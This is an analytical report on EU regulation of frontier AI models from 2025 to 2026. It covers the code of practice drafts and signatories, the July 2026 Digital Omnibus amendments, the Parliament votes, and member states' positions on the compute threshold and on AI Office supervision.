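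In a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), CDT Europe, the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others complained that the third draft also made it optional to assess risks from child sexual abuse material and from intimate images made without consent. The groups answered three arguments for the change. The first was that companies could comply more easily if the code resembled their existing safety frameworks, but the groups replied that almost none of those frameworks dealt seriously with human rights. The second was that such harms arise mainly in finished products, to which they replied that bias also comes from how a developer trains a model. The third was that a systemic risk must come from a model's high-impact capabilities, which they considered a misreading of the Act.

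The experts had the better legal argument, because the Act's definition ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and much weaker models can also discriminate. The point about training is stronger, because a company that builds its product on someone else's model usually can't remove such a bias itself.

The final text is a compromise. Discrimination is not one of the four mandatory risks, but companies must consider it, along with privacy and child sexual abuse material, when they list possible risks. They may still conclude that none of these is systemic, but must then describe to the AI Office how they identified the risks.

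Some groups wanted the experts to require outside testing before release. Developers said that there were too few good evaluators and feared that the requirement would turn into an approval system. In the second draft, the experts therefore specified when outside assessment was necessary and made clear that a developer could disagree with an evaluator's recommendations. The third draft, according to the European Commission, required outside assessment before release unless the model was "sufficiently safe". The final text keeps outside testing as the default.

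Smaller firms gained only modest relief. In the second draft, the experts promised them simpler ways to comply "where appropriate". Under the final text, small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger ones known as small mid-caps, can write less detailed model reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation, but they must still assess the risks. Because such models cost so much to train, this part of the code probably affects very few companies.

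Whistleblower protection weakened after the second draft, which had a full commitment to reporting channels and protection. The third draft had only a shorter promise not to retaliate. The final chapter mentions not retaliating only as one example of a "healthy risk culture", although EU whistleblower law still applies. The nine experts seem to have been unhappy with the result. In a statement accompanying the final text, they described the current legal protections as limited and asked the AI Office to set up its own channel for reports.

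### Did the code go too far or not far enough?

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, which Joel Kaplan said created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The European Commission maintains that the code does not create new obligations or extend existing ones.

Meta's complaint has some basis, because Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, forecasts of future capabilities or the division of responsibilities among executives. The Commission can answer that companies may choose another method, but it expects those that don't follow the code to explain how their own measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with the code. The code is therefore likely to influence how the Commission judges every frontier developer, including those that refuse to sign.

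Civil-society groups feared that the experts were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code" so that more companies would sign. The drafts partly support this concern. Successive versions dropped the numerical indicators, removed discrimination from the mandatory list and reduced whistleblower protection. But outside testing remained despite developers' objections, as did the requirement not to proceed when risks are unacceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers on testing and security.

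### Which companies count as developers

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, rather than the code, determine which companies fall under the rules. The Commission also published these in July 2025, after a consultation in April and May. They explain when a model counts as general-purpose, when it carries systemic risk and who counts as its provider, the Act's term for the company legally responsible for it. They also contain the 10^23 rule of thumb and the methods for estimating training compute.

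The nine experts said in their statement that they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could cross the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or give developers a fast way to contest the systemic-risk label. The guidelines could not change the threshold, because changing it requires a delegated act.

The experts also wanted far more staff for the AI Office. They supported a proposal for 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall.

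### Who has signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Mistral signed less than a month after Arthur Mensch asked for a two-year pause. By February 2026 there were 29 signatories, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

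The list has since shrunk. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, plus xAI, which had signed one chapter. The 21 include Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, probably have no systemic-risk models, so the safety chapter has little practical effect on them.

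Meta, which refused to sign, is the most prominent American company missing from the list. In August 2026 it did accept a separate EU code on identifying AI-generated content, according to *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026).

Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to only part of the code. On 31 July 2025 it said it would sign the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), but it objected to the copyright provisions. It must therefore show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. For the systemic-risk rules, it has the same status as OpenAI or Google.

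The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either. If they place a systemic-risk model on the EU market, they have the same duties under Article 55 as a signatory.

### What signing changes in law

A company that signs the code keeps the same legal duties but can more easily show that it meets them. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the code was adequate for this purpose. The July 2026 law amended the provisions on approving such codes.

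The Act presumes that companies following harmonised standards comply with the law, while signatories may only "rely on" the code to demonstrate compliance. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) therefore overstates the benefit of signing when it describes it as a "presumption of conformity". In the third draft, the experts wrote that following the code was not conclusive evidence of compliance. In principle, the Commission could still find that a company had followed the code and broken the law, though it would struggle to explain why after approving the code.

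Signing the code has practical advantages. The European Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, while other companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. Bertuzzi also reported that the American government had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

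In the first year, until August 2026, the AI Office was lenient with signatories, treating those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. A company can withdraw its signature at any time. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, and if it updates the text, it will invite each signatory to sign again.

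## What the Digital Omnibus proposed in November 2025 and what became law in July 2026

The code of practice filled in the details of the systemic-risk rules, but only a new law could change or delay the rules themselves. The Commission proposed such a law on 19 November 2025, less than five months after it refused the chief executives' request for a pause. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) contains 33 numbered amendments to the AI Act, and only one changes the chapter on AI models.

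The Commission's main concern was high-risk systems. The technical standards for them were late, and some governments were late in choosing the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission estimated that the amendments would save businesses, public administrations and the public between €297 million and €433 million. It did not carry out an impact assessment, because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". That description fits many of them, but it does not really fit the delay of up to 16 months to the rules on hiring and policing.

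### Eight months of negotiation

The Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees adopted a joint position on 18 March, as Inside Privacy reported in *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The full Parliament followed on 26 March.

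Negotiators met on 6 May and reached a provisional deal by 7 May, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). National ambassadors in Brussels confirmed the text on 13 May. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026), they also promised the Council would accept the text if Parliament adopted it at first reading.

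Parliament did so on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The presidents of both signed the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), on 8 July. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it took effect three days later instead of the usual 20. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August, and would have if the law had taken effect a week later.

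### Later dates and new bans

The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules start to apply after it formally confirmed that standards or other support were available. The rules for sensitive uses would apply six months after that confirmation, and the rules for AI in regulated products after 12 months. If the Commission had confirmed this on 1 March 2027, for example, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would have had to comply from 1 September 2027. Without a confirmation, the rules for sensitive uses would have applied from 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028.

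Parliament and the Council both wanted fixed dates instead, and the final law uses the latest dates the Commission had proposed. Companies can plan with more certainty, but the rules will not start early even if the standards are ready well before then.

The institutions also negotiated the deadline for a duty that directly affects frontier developers. Article 50(2) requires companies to mark text, images, audio and video that their AI systems generate, so that software can detect where the content came from. The Commission wanted to give systems already on the market until 2 February 2027. Parliament preferred 2 November 2026, according to its position summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The institutions settled on 2 December 2026. Systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 got no extra time.

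Parliament and the Council also made changes that the Commission had not proposed. They banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended to generate such material and those that lack reasonable safeguards against it. They also moved AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and into the EU's machinery law. They could have amended Article 55 too, but did not.

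### The three texts compared

The final law treats AI systems and AI models very differently:

| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Proposal of November 2025 | Final law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses; 2 August 2027 for regulated products | 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirms that support is available; at the latest 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
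| Marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Systems already on the market have until 2 February 2027 | Systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 51 to 55 (classification and duties of model developers) | Apply from 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |
| Article 56(6) (approval of codes of practice) | The Commission may approve a code by implementing act | The Commission only publishes an assessment | The Commission only publishes an assessment |
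| Supervision of systems built on general-purpose models | The AI Office may supervise if one company makes both model and system | The AI Office alone supervises; the Commission defines its powers later | The AI Office alone supervises, including within company groups, with more exceptions; the law defines its powers |
| AI Office resources | No specific clause | No clause, but an estimate of 53 posts | "Adequate resources", subject to the EU budget |
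| Fines for model developers (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from 2 August 2026 | No change | No change |
| Review clause (Article 112) | Report on the whole Act by August 2029 | No change | No change |

The final law leaves Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, as its amendments go from Article 50 to Article 56. They also go from Article 77 to Article 95, so the law does not change Articles 88 to 94, which contain the Commission's enforcement powers over model developers. It does not amend Articles 101 or 112 either.

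Article 51 appears once, in an updated list of the Commission's powers to adopt delegated acts. The list already included the power to change the 10^25 threshold. Parliament and the Council replaced it solely to add two powers, one over high-risk systems and one over the bodies that certify them.

The omnibus also left the exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market unchanged. The wording is the same in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) and in the firm's marked-up copy of the final version. In the proposal, the Commission promised to work "with priority" on guidance about the exemption, but its examples came from medicines and medical devices. The omnibus therefore did not settle how far the systemic-risk rules cover models that a company uses only internally.

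### The Commission's lost power to approve a code

The only amendment to the model chapter concerns codes of practice. Under the 2024 text, officials first assessed whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and published their assessment, as the Commission and the AI Board did in August 2025. The Commission could then approve the code through an implementing act, a binding measure that sets out how to apply an existing law. Approval would have given the code "general validity" throughout the EU.

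The final law removes the Commission's power to take that further step. The Commission must still assess whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publish the result. It must also keep monitoring whether the code achieves its aims.

The change takes away some of the code's potential authority. A committee of national representatives votes on an implementing act of this kind before the Commission can adopt it. Approval would have shown that governments supported the code, and it might have given companies and courts a firmer basis for relying on it, though how much firmer is unclear because the Act did not define "general validity". Approval might also have made the code a stronger benchmark for Meta and others that had not signed, but it probably would not have made it legally binding on them.

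In recital 41, part of the law's introductory text, Parliament and the Council argue that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity, so formal approval is not strictly necessary. In its proposal, the Commission had made only the more general argument that the EU should adopt uniform conditions by implementing act where strictly necessary. The Council presidency added the point about limited legal effect, according to its March 2026 explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (Council of the EU, 2026).

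This reasoning is a little circular, since approval was one way for a code to gain more legal effect. But the practical loss is probably small, because companies can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, and an assessment is easier to renew than an implementing act when the AI Office updates the code.

The proposal replaced only the first part of Article 56(6). Read literally, this would have left the approval power in place, although the Commission's explanation said it would be removed. Parliament and the Council corrected the error by replacing the whole paragraph, but their recital cites Article 54(2), which deals with a foreign developer's representative in the EU, as a basis for relying on codes. They almost certainly meant Article 55(2), which allows developers of systemic-risk models to rely on codes. The mistake has no practical effect because a recital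 cannot override an article.

The Commission can no longer give a code general validity, but it keeps a stronger power under Article 56(9), which the omnibus does not amend. If it finds a code inadequate, it can adopt an implementing act that sets common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55. These rules would apply to every developer, including those that had not signed the code.

Using this fallback would be awkward now, because the Commission has already found the current code adequate. It would probably have to publish a new assessment explaining what had changed, for example that the tests in the code no longer suited the most capable models. It could do this as part of its duty to keep monitoring the code.

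### Other amendments that affect model developers

The new Article 4a is outside the model chapter but also matters to companies that develop models. It allows them to use sensitive personal data, such as information about health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The 2024 Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The Commission wanted to allow the wider use where it was "necessary and proportionate", but the Council restored a test of strict necessity, as SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reported. The final law keeps the stricter test and does not require anyone to look for bias.

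The amended Article 25 adds a requirement that a company making a high-risk system agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and help they will provide. Parliament and the Council added AI models to the list of supplies this covers and made breaches subject to fines. A frontier developer whose model is part of a recruitment tool must therefore give the tool's maker what it needs to comply with the law.

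This could help downstream companies, which build products on someone else's model, because they usually cannot examine the model themselves. But the duty is part of the high-risk rules, so it will not apply before December 2027.

### Who supervises a chatbot

The largest change for frontier developers is the new Article 75, which makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of an AI system if the same company developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)* dates this arrangement from 2 August 2026. Legally, the AI Office is the Commission, so the Commission now supervises these products as well as the models.

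Suppose a company trains a systemic-risk model and builds a chatbot on it. The four duties of Article 55 apply to the model. The chatbot is an AI system, so separate rules apply to it. The company must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, mark the content the chatbot generates, and take reasonable steps to prevent it from generating the banned sexual images. If the company offers the chatbot for screening job applicants, the high-risk rules will apply too.

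The AI Office supervises both the model and the chatbot, but its new powers in Articles 75a to 75d cover only the chatbot. If officials suspect that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, they must use the separate powers over model developers, which the omnibus left unchanged.

The supervisor may change if other companies are involved. If a subsidiary in the same group builds the chatbot, the AI Office still supervises it. If an unrelated start-up builds a chatbot on the same model, a national authority usually supervises the start-up. If a retailer uses the original chatbot to answer its customers, the AI Office supervises the chatbot's maker and a national authority supervises the retailer.

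The AI Office also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines, regardless of who made the underlying model. The Commission designates these platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, and each has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

### How the division of responsibility changed

All three institutions accepted central supervision in principle but disagreed about its limits. The Commission had proposed one exception, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Council of the EU also wanted national authorities to remain responsible for systems in law enforcement, border management, the courts and finance. The final law includes versions of all these exceptions and another for critical infrastructure.

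These exceptions apply when the AI Office's authority is based on the link between the system and its model, but systems on very large platforms have no exceptions.

The rule for company groups appeared after the Commission's proposal and the Council presidency's March note, which both refer to systems and models from "the same provider". Under that wording, a group could have argued that the AI Office had no authority over its chatbot because one subsidiary had trained the model and another had built the chatbot. The final wording prevents this by covering all providers in the same "undertaking", a term in EU law for a business as a whole.

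Parliament wanted national authorities to have a larger role in supervising AI on very large platforms. According to its summary, it proposed letting the authority in the company's home country act if the Commission had not opened proceedings over the same infringement. The final law only lets national authorities ask the AI Office to investigate. They must give solid reasons, and the AI Office must tell them within four months whether it will act.

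### Inspections, commitments and penalties

The Commission's proposal left most of the AI Office's enforcement powers over systems to be defined later in an implementing act. The Council presidency's compromise text put more of the detail into the law itself, some of it taken from the Digital Services Act. This took longer to negotiate, but it allowed Parliament and the Council to set limits on the powers and gave companies clearer rights of defence.

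The AI Office can begin an investigation by requesting information. The company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must not be false or misleading. It must answer a request made by formal decision. Officials can also order the company to give them access to the chatbot, explain how it works and preserve relevant data.

Inspectors may enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, national authorities must help the inspectors, using the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary. Inspectors cannot enter premises outside the EU, and most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States, so physical inspections may often reach sales and legal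 teams rather than the people who trained the model.

A company can offer commitments to settle the case, such as adding a filter against sexual images. If the AI Office accepts them, they become legally binding and it closes the case. It can reopen the case if:

- the facts change materially;
- the company breaks its commitments; or
- the company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

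If the case continues, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings before deciding that the company has broken the law. It can then order changes and impose a fine. It must publish these decisions and any that make commitments binding, but it can protect confidential information.

The AI Office can also impose periodic penalties to make a company cooperate or obey a decision. For each day of delay, the company can be charged up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so it could owe up to €5 million a day. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase these penalties.

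The new powers cover only AI systems, but they might indirectly help the AI Office supervise models. Under Article 75a, the AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the systemic-risk rules are part of that Act. If inspectors investigating a chatbot found an internal report on dangerous capabilities of the underlying model, the AI Office might be able to use it in a case under Article 55. In its proposal, the Commission expected "synergies" between supervising systems and evaluating models.

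Inspectors must, however, tell the company the subject and purpose of the investigation, and a company would have good grounds to object if a narrow case about labelling became a general search for evidence about its model. The Court of Justice would probably have to decide how far the investigation could go.

### Staff and money

In the proposal, the European Commission estimated that the additional work would require 53 full-time staff and cost about €11.9 million in 2026 and 2027. It planned to fill 38 new posts and move 15 people from other work in the AI Office, although it described the existing staff as fully occupied. All 53 were for supervising AI systems and setting up a "sandbox", in which companies can test new systems under supervision. None were for supervising models, and the transfers could take people away from that work.

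Parliament pressed for adequate funding and enough staff who understood the technology. The result was Article 64(3), under which the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources" to enforce the Act. The more specific wording on permanent staff and technical expertise is in recital 29, which does not bind the Commission in the same way.

Article 64(3) covers the whole Act, so it is the only new provision that directly supports enforcement of the systemic-risk rules. It does not guarantee a number of posts, and it leaves the level of funding to the EU's normal budget process. But the AI Office can now cite a legal duty when it asks for the larger staff that the experts who drafted the safety chapter wanted.

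## Which parties and governments defended the model rules, 2025 to 2026

The European Parliament held two main votes on the Digital Omnibus on AI in 2026, both on the whole package. A member who wanted to keep Article 55 and one who wanted to abolish it could therefore vote the same way, for instance because both wanted to delay the high-risk rules. Amendments, and the comments governments sent one another during the negotiations, are better evidence than these votes of what politicians thought of the model rules.

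### The votes of March and June 2026

Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees approved their joint text on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*. The full Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

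The vote on the final deal, on 16 June, was much less lopsided: 423 for, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's roll call breaks it down by group:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| S&D | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/EFA | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| ECR | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe | 20 | 6 | 51 |
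| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| No group | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The three groups to the right of the EPP supplied 135 of the 174 abstentions. Some of their members had clearly changed position since March. The rest of the chamber has only about 525 members, so at least about 40 of the 569 votes in March, and probably many more, must have come from those three groups. In June, 33 members of those groups voted for the deal.

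The EPP, S&D and Renew cast 338 votes for the deal, enough to pass it without other groups' support because abstentions don't count against a text at this stage. Although the EPP can form a majority with the groups to its right, it passed this law with the centre and most of the Greens.

### Why members abstained or voted against

Pisonero Hernández reported the groups' reasons in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Piotr Müller, a Polish ECR member, said the day before the vote that his group would abstain because the law did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. Patriots for Europe, Europe of Sovereign Nations and Renew also thought it did not go far enough, although five out of six of Renew's voting members supported it.

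The Patriots went further and tried to reject the deal through a procedural motion, but lost by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions. The ECR submitted amendments, but the chamber never voted on them because a majority already backed the agreed text.

The Greens and The Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the AI Act. Both groups welcomed the new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people, but most Greens voted for the deal and most members of The Left voted against it.

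Most of the abstaining groups wanted more deregulation, while The Left wanted less, so the abstentions and votes against cannot be added together as a measure of opposition to either weaker or stronger rules. Opposition to any reopening of the Act is at least an indirect defence of the model rules, since it covers all the chapters. The right's general demand for more simplification could include the model rules, but the complaints that Pisonero Hernández reported did not single them out.

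Only 7 of the 73 French members who voted supported the deal, while 57 abstained and 9 voted against. By comparison, 66 of 90 German members, 41 of 56 Spanish members and 19 of 21 Swedish members supported it. Italian and Polish members were more divided, with 36 Italians voting for the deal and 32 abstaining, and 27 Poles voting for it and 19 abstaining.

The strength of the French far right only partly explains this. The three groups to the right of the EPP hold about 35 of France's 81 seats, so more than 20 of the French abstentions must have come from other groups. Grégory Allione, a Renew member, abstained. Pisonero Hernández's account of the debate contains no specifically French reason. The abstentions are not evidence that these members supported the French government's position in favour of looser model rules, because members of the Parliament do not vote on their government's instructions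 and several of these parties oppose the government.

### The two rapporteurs

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, led the work for the internal market committee, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, led it for the civil liberties committee. Their first draft contained only the points they could both agree on, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*. Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act* reported that the draft made only minor changes to the Commission's proposal. This favoured the status quo for the model rules, because the Commission had barely changed them and either rapporteur could keep a new amendment to them out of the joint draft.

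In the European Parliament's announcement of the provisional deal in May, Kokalari said the deal would "pause the high-risk requirements" and argued that Europe had to "make it easier to build AI". McNamara instead emphasised the ban on sexual images and said the deal gave the EU "the tools to act" against systems that "compromise fundamental rights or human dignity". Neither mentioned the rules for AI models.

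That silence is weak evidence, since negotiators usually talk about what they have changed, but neither statement publicly defended Article 55. The clearest defence from Parliament was still the March 2025 warning from lawmakers who had worked on the original Act, and that was about the code of practice.

In a briefing on the omnibus, Parliament's own researchers warned members that simplification could upset the "fragile equilibrium" of the Act's original negotiations (EPRS, 2026). The warning was about the Act in general, but it applies particularly well to the model rules, which had nearly kept the law from passing in 2023. Reopening them would probably have revived the same dispute, with only a few months left before the high-risk deadline.

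### Amendments in Parliament

By mid-February, committee members had tabled amendments numbered up to 450, according to the European Parliament's *Amendementen 318* (2026), one of the published volumes. European Outdoor Group's *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments on the AI Omnibus*, a summary for makers of outdoor equipment, describes amendments 251 and 252, which opposed replacing implementing acts with guidance in several articles, including Article 56 on codes of practice. The amendments failed on that article, as the final law removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act.

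PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* reported that the committees' text kept the main trigger for the systemic-risk rules, a threshold of 10^25 operations. It also reported new wording that would require companies to document incidents involving systemic-risk models in a "consistent manner". If the committees meant this to change the incident duty in Article 55, the change did not reach the final law, which left that article as it was.

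Several groups tabled further amendments before the March vote in the full chamber. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the transport technology association ERTICO, covers proposals by Virginie Joron and Jaroslav Bžoch of the Patriots and by members of the ECR, The Left and Europe of Sovereign Nations. The amendments it describes dealt with high-risk systems, the use of sensitive data to correct bias, and inspections. Even groups that wanted to cut regulation much more put considerable effort into the high-risk rules, where many more European companies stood to gain.

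Any amendments from the right or the left to Articles 51 to 55, to the Commission's enforcement powers over model developers, or to the fines those developers face also failed.

### Governments did not all want looser rules

Cyprus, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2026, circulated a draft of the omnibus on 12 February, the Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026). The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects written replies from 21 governments. The governments wrote these comments for one another rather than for the public, so they are more specific than ministers' speeches. But they are not final positions. Germany called its views preliminary, and Estonia's parliament had not yet approved a mandate.

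In their replies, several governments opposed parts of the proposed deregulation. Stieffatre reports in *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* that an earlier round of comments had already moved the Council towards a stricter text than the Commission's. In the second round, Poland, Belgium, Greece, Spain and Austria opposed giving existing systems six more months to mark AI-generated content. Poland called this a "key red line" but was willing to consider a shorter delay. Austria also wanted the high-risk rules to apply on time, with only the penalties delayed, so that authorities could start by giving companies guidance.

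Denmark and Finland wanted to keep the omnibus narrow. Denmark argued that its main purpose should remain later deadlines for high-risk systems, and Finland feared that additions such as new bans would delay it until close to August. Their argument also applied to any attempt to reopen another chapter of the AI Act, though neither government was talking about the model rules.

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in 2025 without saying which rules he meant. In its comments, the Swedish government strongly supported the later dates for high-risk systems. It also wanted to free companies from documenting why a system in a sensitive area did not count as high-risk. These positions are consistent with Kristersson having meant mainly the high-risk rules.

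### France asks for a higher threshold

France made the most direct request to narrow the systemic-risk rules. It proposed amending Article 51 to raise the threshold for presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities from 10^25 to 10^26 operations.

A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations is well above the present threshold of 10^25 but would have fallen far below the French threshold of 10^26. Training on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips takes just over three weeks to reach the present threshold and would take more than seven months to reach the French one.

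France argued that the threshold no longer reflected the state of the art and imposed heavy duties on models with no proven systemic risk. It said a higher threshold would let the authorities concentrate on models that deserved attention, without holding back innovation.

France's first reason is a good one. The systemic-risk category is supposed to cover the most capable models, but a fixed threshold will catch more and more ordinary ones as computing gets cheaper. The experts who wrote the safety chapter of the code had also suggested raising the threshold.

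The second reason is weaker. Testing is one of the duties that the threshold triggers, so officials who had to wait for proof of a model's risks would often be asking for results from tests that nobody had been obliged to run. Developers also keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations today can be much more capable than one trained with the same amount a few years ago.

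The Commission could still have designated models between the two thresholds one by one. But the burden of proof would have shifted from the developer to the Commission, which would have had to find each model and make the case for designating it.

Mistral could have benefited, depending on how much computing its largest models use, though France did not mention any company. France also did not say which models would fall below the new threshold or how the change would help innovation, and a tenfold increase in one step is hard to justify without that information. The final law kept the threshold at 10^25, but the Commission can still change it by delegated act.

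### France also wanted more control over codes

France wanted to keep the Commission's power to approve the code of practice by implementing act as a formal safeguard. It expressed a "strong reservation" about removing this power and asked the Council to delete that amendment. It made the same objection for codes on marking AI-generated content, which it considered important for fighting information manipulation.

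France said that only the procedure for implementing acts gave governments effective control over texts with such far-reaching consequences. National representatives can block an implementing act of this kind, whereas the AI Board only gives an opinion when the Commission assesses a code.

This is a fair point about the code's safety chapter, which in practice decides much of what Article 55 demands. France lost, however.

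France is hard to classify as either a defender or an opponent of the model rules. It wanted them to cover fewer companies, but it also wanted governments to have more control over the code that explains them. In 2023 it had argued for codes instead of legal duties. By 2026 it accepted that the duties existed and was arguing about how widely they applied and who approved the code.

### Germany's definition of a model developer

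Germany had sided with France in 2023. In its comments on the model chapter, it asked for clearer rules on which companies count as developers, but not for lighter duties for frontier developers.

One German request was to write into the Act the Commission's existing rule of thumb on fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further for its own purposes. Under that rule, the company becomes the provider of a model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the company would have to use more than 10^25 of its own, which very few businesses would ever do.

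Germany had suggested putting the definition in Article 53. This would hardly have changed the substance, but it would have given downstream companies the certainty of a law instead of guidelines that the Commission can rewrite. The final text did not amend Article 53.

Germany also made a request that matters more for frontier developers. It asked that the Act clarify that a company does not become a model provider merely by sharing a model within its corporate group. It added that the duties must apply once the model leaves the group.

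Germany may have been thinking of industrial groups in which one subsidiary develops a model for the others. A carmaker that does this with a modest model is unlikely to endanger the public. But the same definition would cover a frontier developer that shares its most powerful unreleased model with a subsidiary. That developer would have a strong argument that the duties did not apply until release, whereas the Commission's view is that developers must manage systemic risk from the start of training.

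### Supervision was the bigger dispute

Governments argued much more about Article 75, which puts the AI Office in sole charge of AI systems that companies build on their own models. In the Council of the EU's collection, the part on Article 75 and the articles added after it runs to about 40 pages, including the draft text, compared with about three pages for Articles 51 to 56.

A government could oppose Article 75 and still support the systemic-risk rules. It might want strict duties for a model's developer but also want its own authority to supervise a chatbot built on that model.

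Germany thought it important that the AI Office oversee AI systems from developers of systemic-risk models, except systems in regulated products. It also supported central supervision of AI on very large platforms. But it was sceptical of centralising further, especially in finance, where it wanted existing authorities to keep their role. It argued that a system's risk should determine who supervises it, while the draft made this depend on who had developed the model. Under the draft, two identical credit-scoring tools could have different supervisors because one company had trained its own model and the other had bought one.

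The Netherlands worried that the AI Office might lack expertise in specialised areas, and that its inspectors could end up on the premises of Dutch police forces or courts that used AI systems under its supervision. It also warned of a possible enforcement gap, because national authorities that suspected a violation could not step in if the AI Office decided not to pursue the case. The Dutch expected general-purpose models to become easier to develop, which would bring more systems under the AI Office. They wanted to limit its role to the duties of the companies that make AI systems, and to protect national authority over areas such as law enforcement, migration and justice. Finland said it was studying the Dutch concerns.

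Austria was the most hostile. It wrote that independent national authorities had to keep supervising police, border, asylum and judicial systems, because supervisors gain deep insight into an organisation's data and internal work. It argued that an EU authority could not "by any stretch be construed to be independent from political functions". This objection is reasonable because the AI Office is part of the Commission. It could also apply to the office's supervision of models, though Austria did not make that argument here.

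Estonia questioned whether exclusive powers for the AI Office were compatible with subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot do the job well enough themselves. It wanted to limit those powers to cross-border cases. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, proposed that the AI Office should act on very large platforms only if the authority in the company's home country had not. It also wanted to see first whether a similar division of powers under the Digital Services Act had worked.

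Spain had no objection to the AI Office's main role but worried about a conflict of interest if the Commission both certified high-risk systems and policed them. France reserved its position on the whole group of articles. Italy understood the reasons for the change but had concerns about the AI Office's powers to inspect and punish companies. Slovakia welcomed a larger role for national authorities and wanted them to be able to raise concerns without waiting for the AI Office to ask.

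### Critics of central supervision who wanted it to be strong

Some governments that resisted the AI Office's new role also tried to stop companies from evading it. Poland feared that most AI supervision would shift from national capitals to Brussels. But it also warned that a company could escape the Office's supervision by placing its model and its chatbot in separate subsidiaries, and it wanted the law to take the real connection between them into account. It insisted that the AI Office would need enough staff and technical resources to respond to incidents as well as specialised agencies do.

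The presidency's February draft already covered companies in the same "undertaking". Czechia and Italy found the word unclear, and Italy suggested "group" instead. The final law keeps "undertaking", according to the European Parliament's summary.

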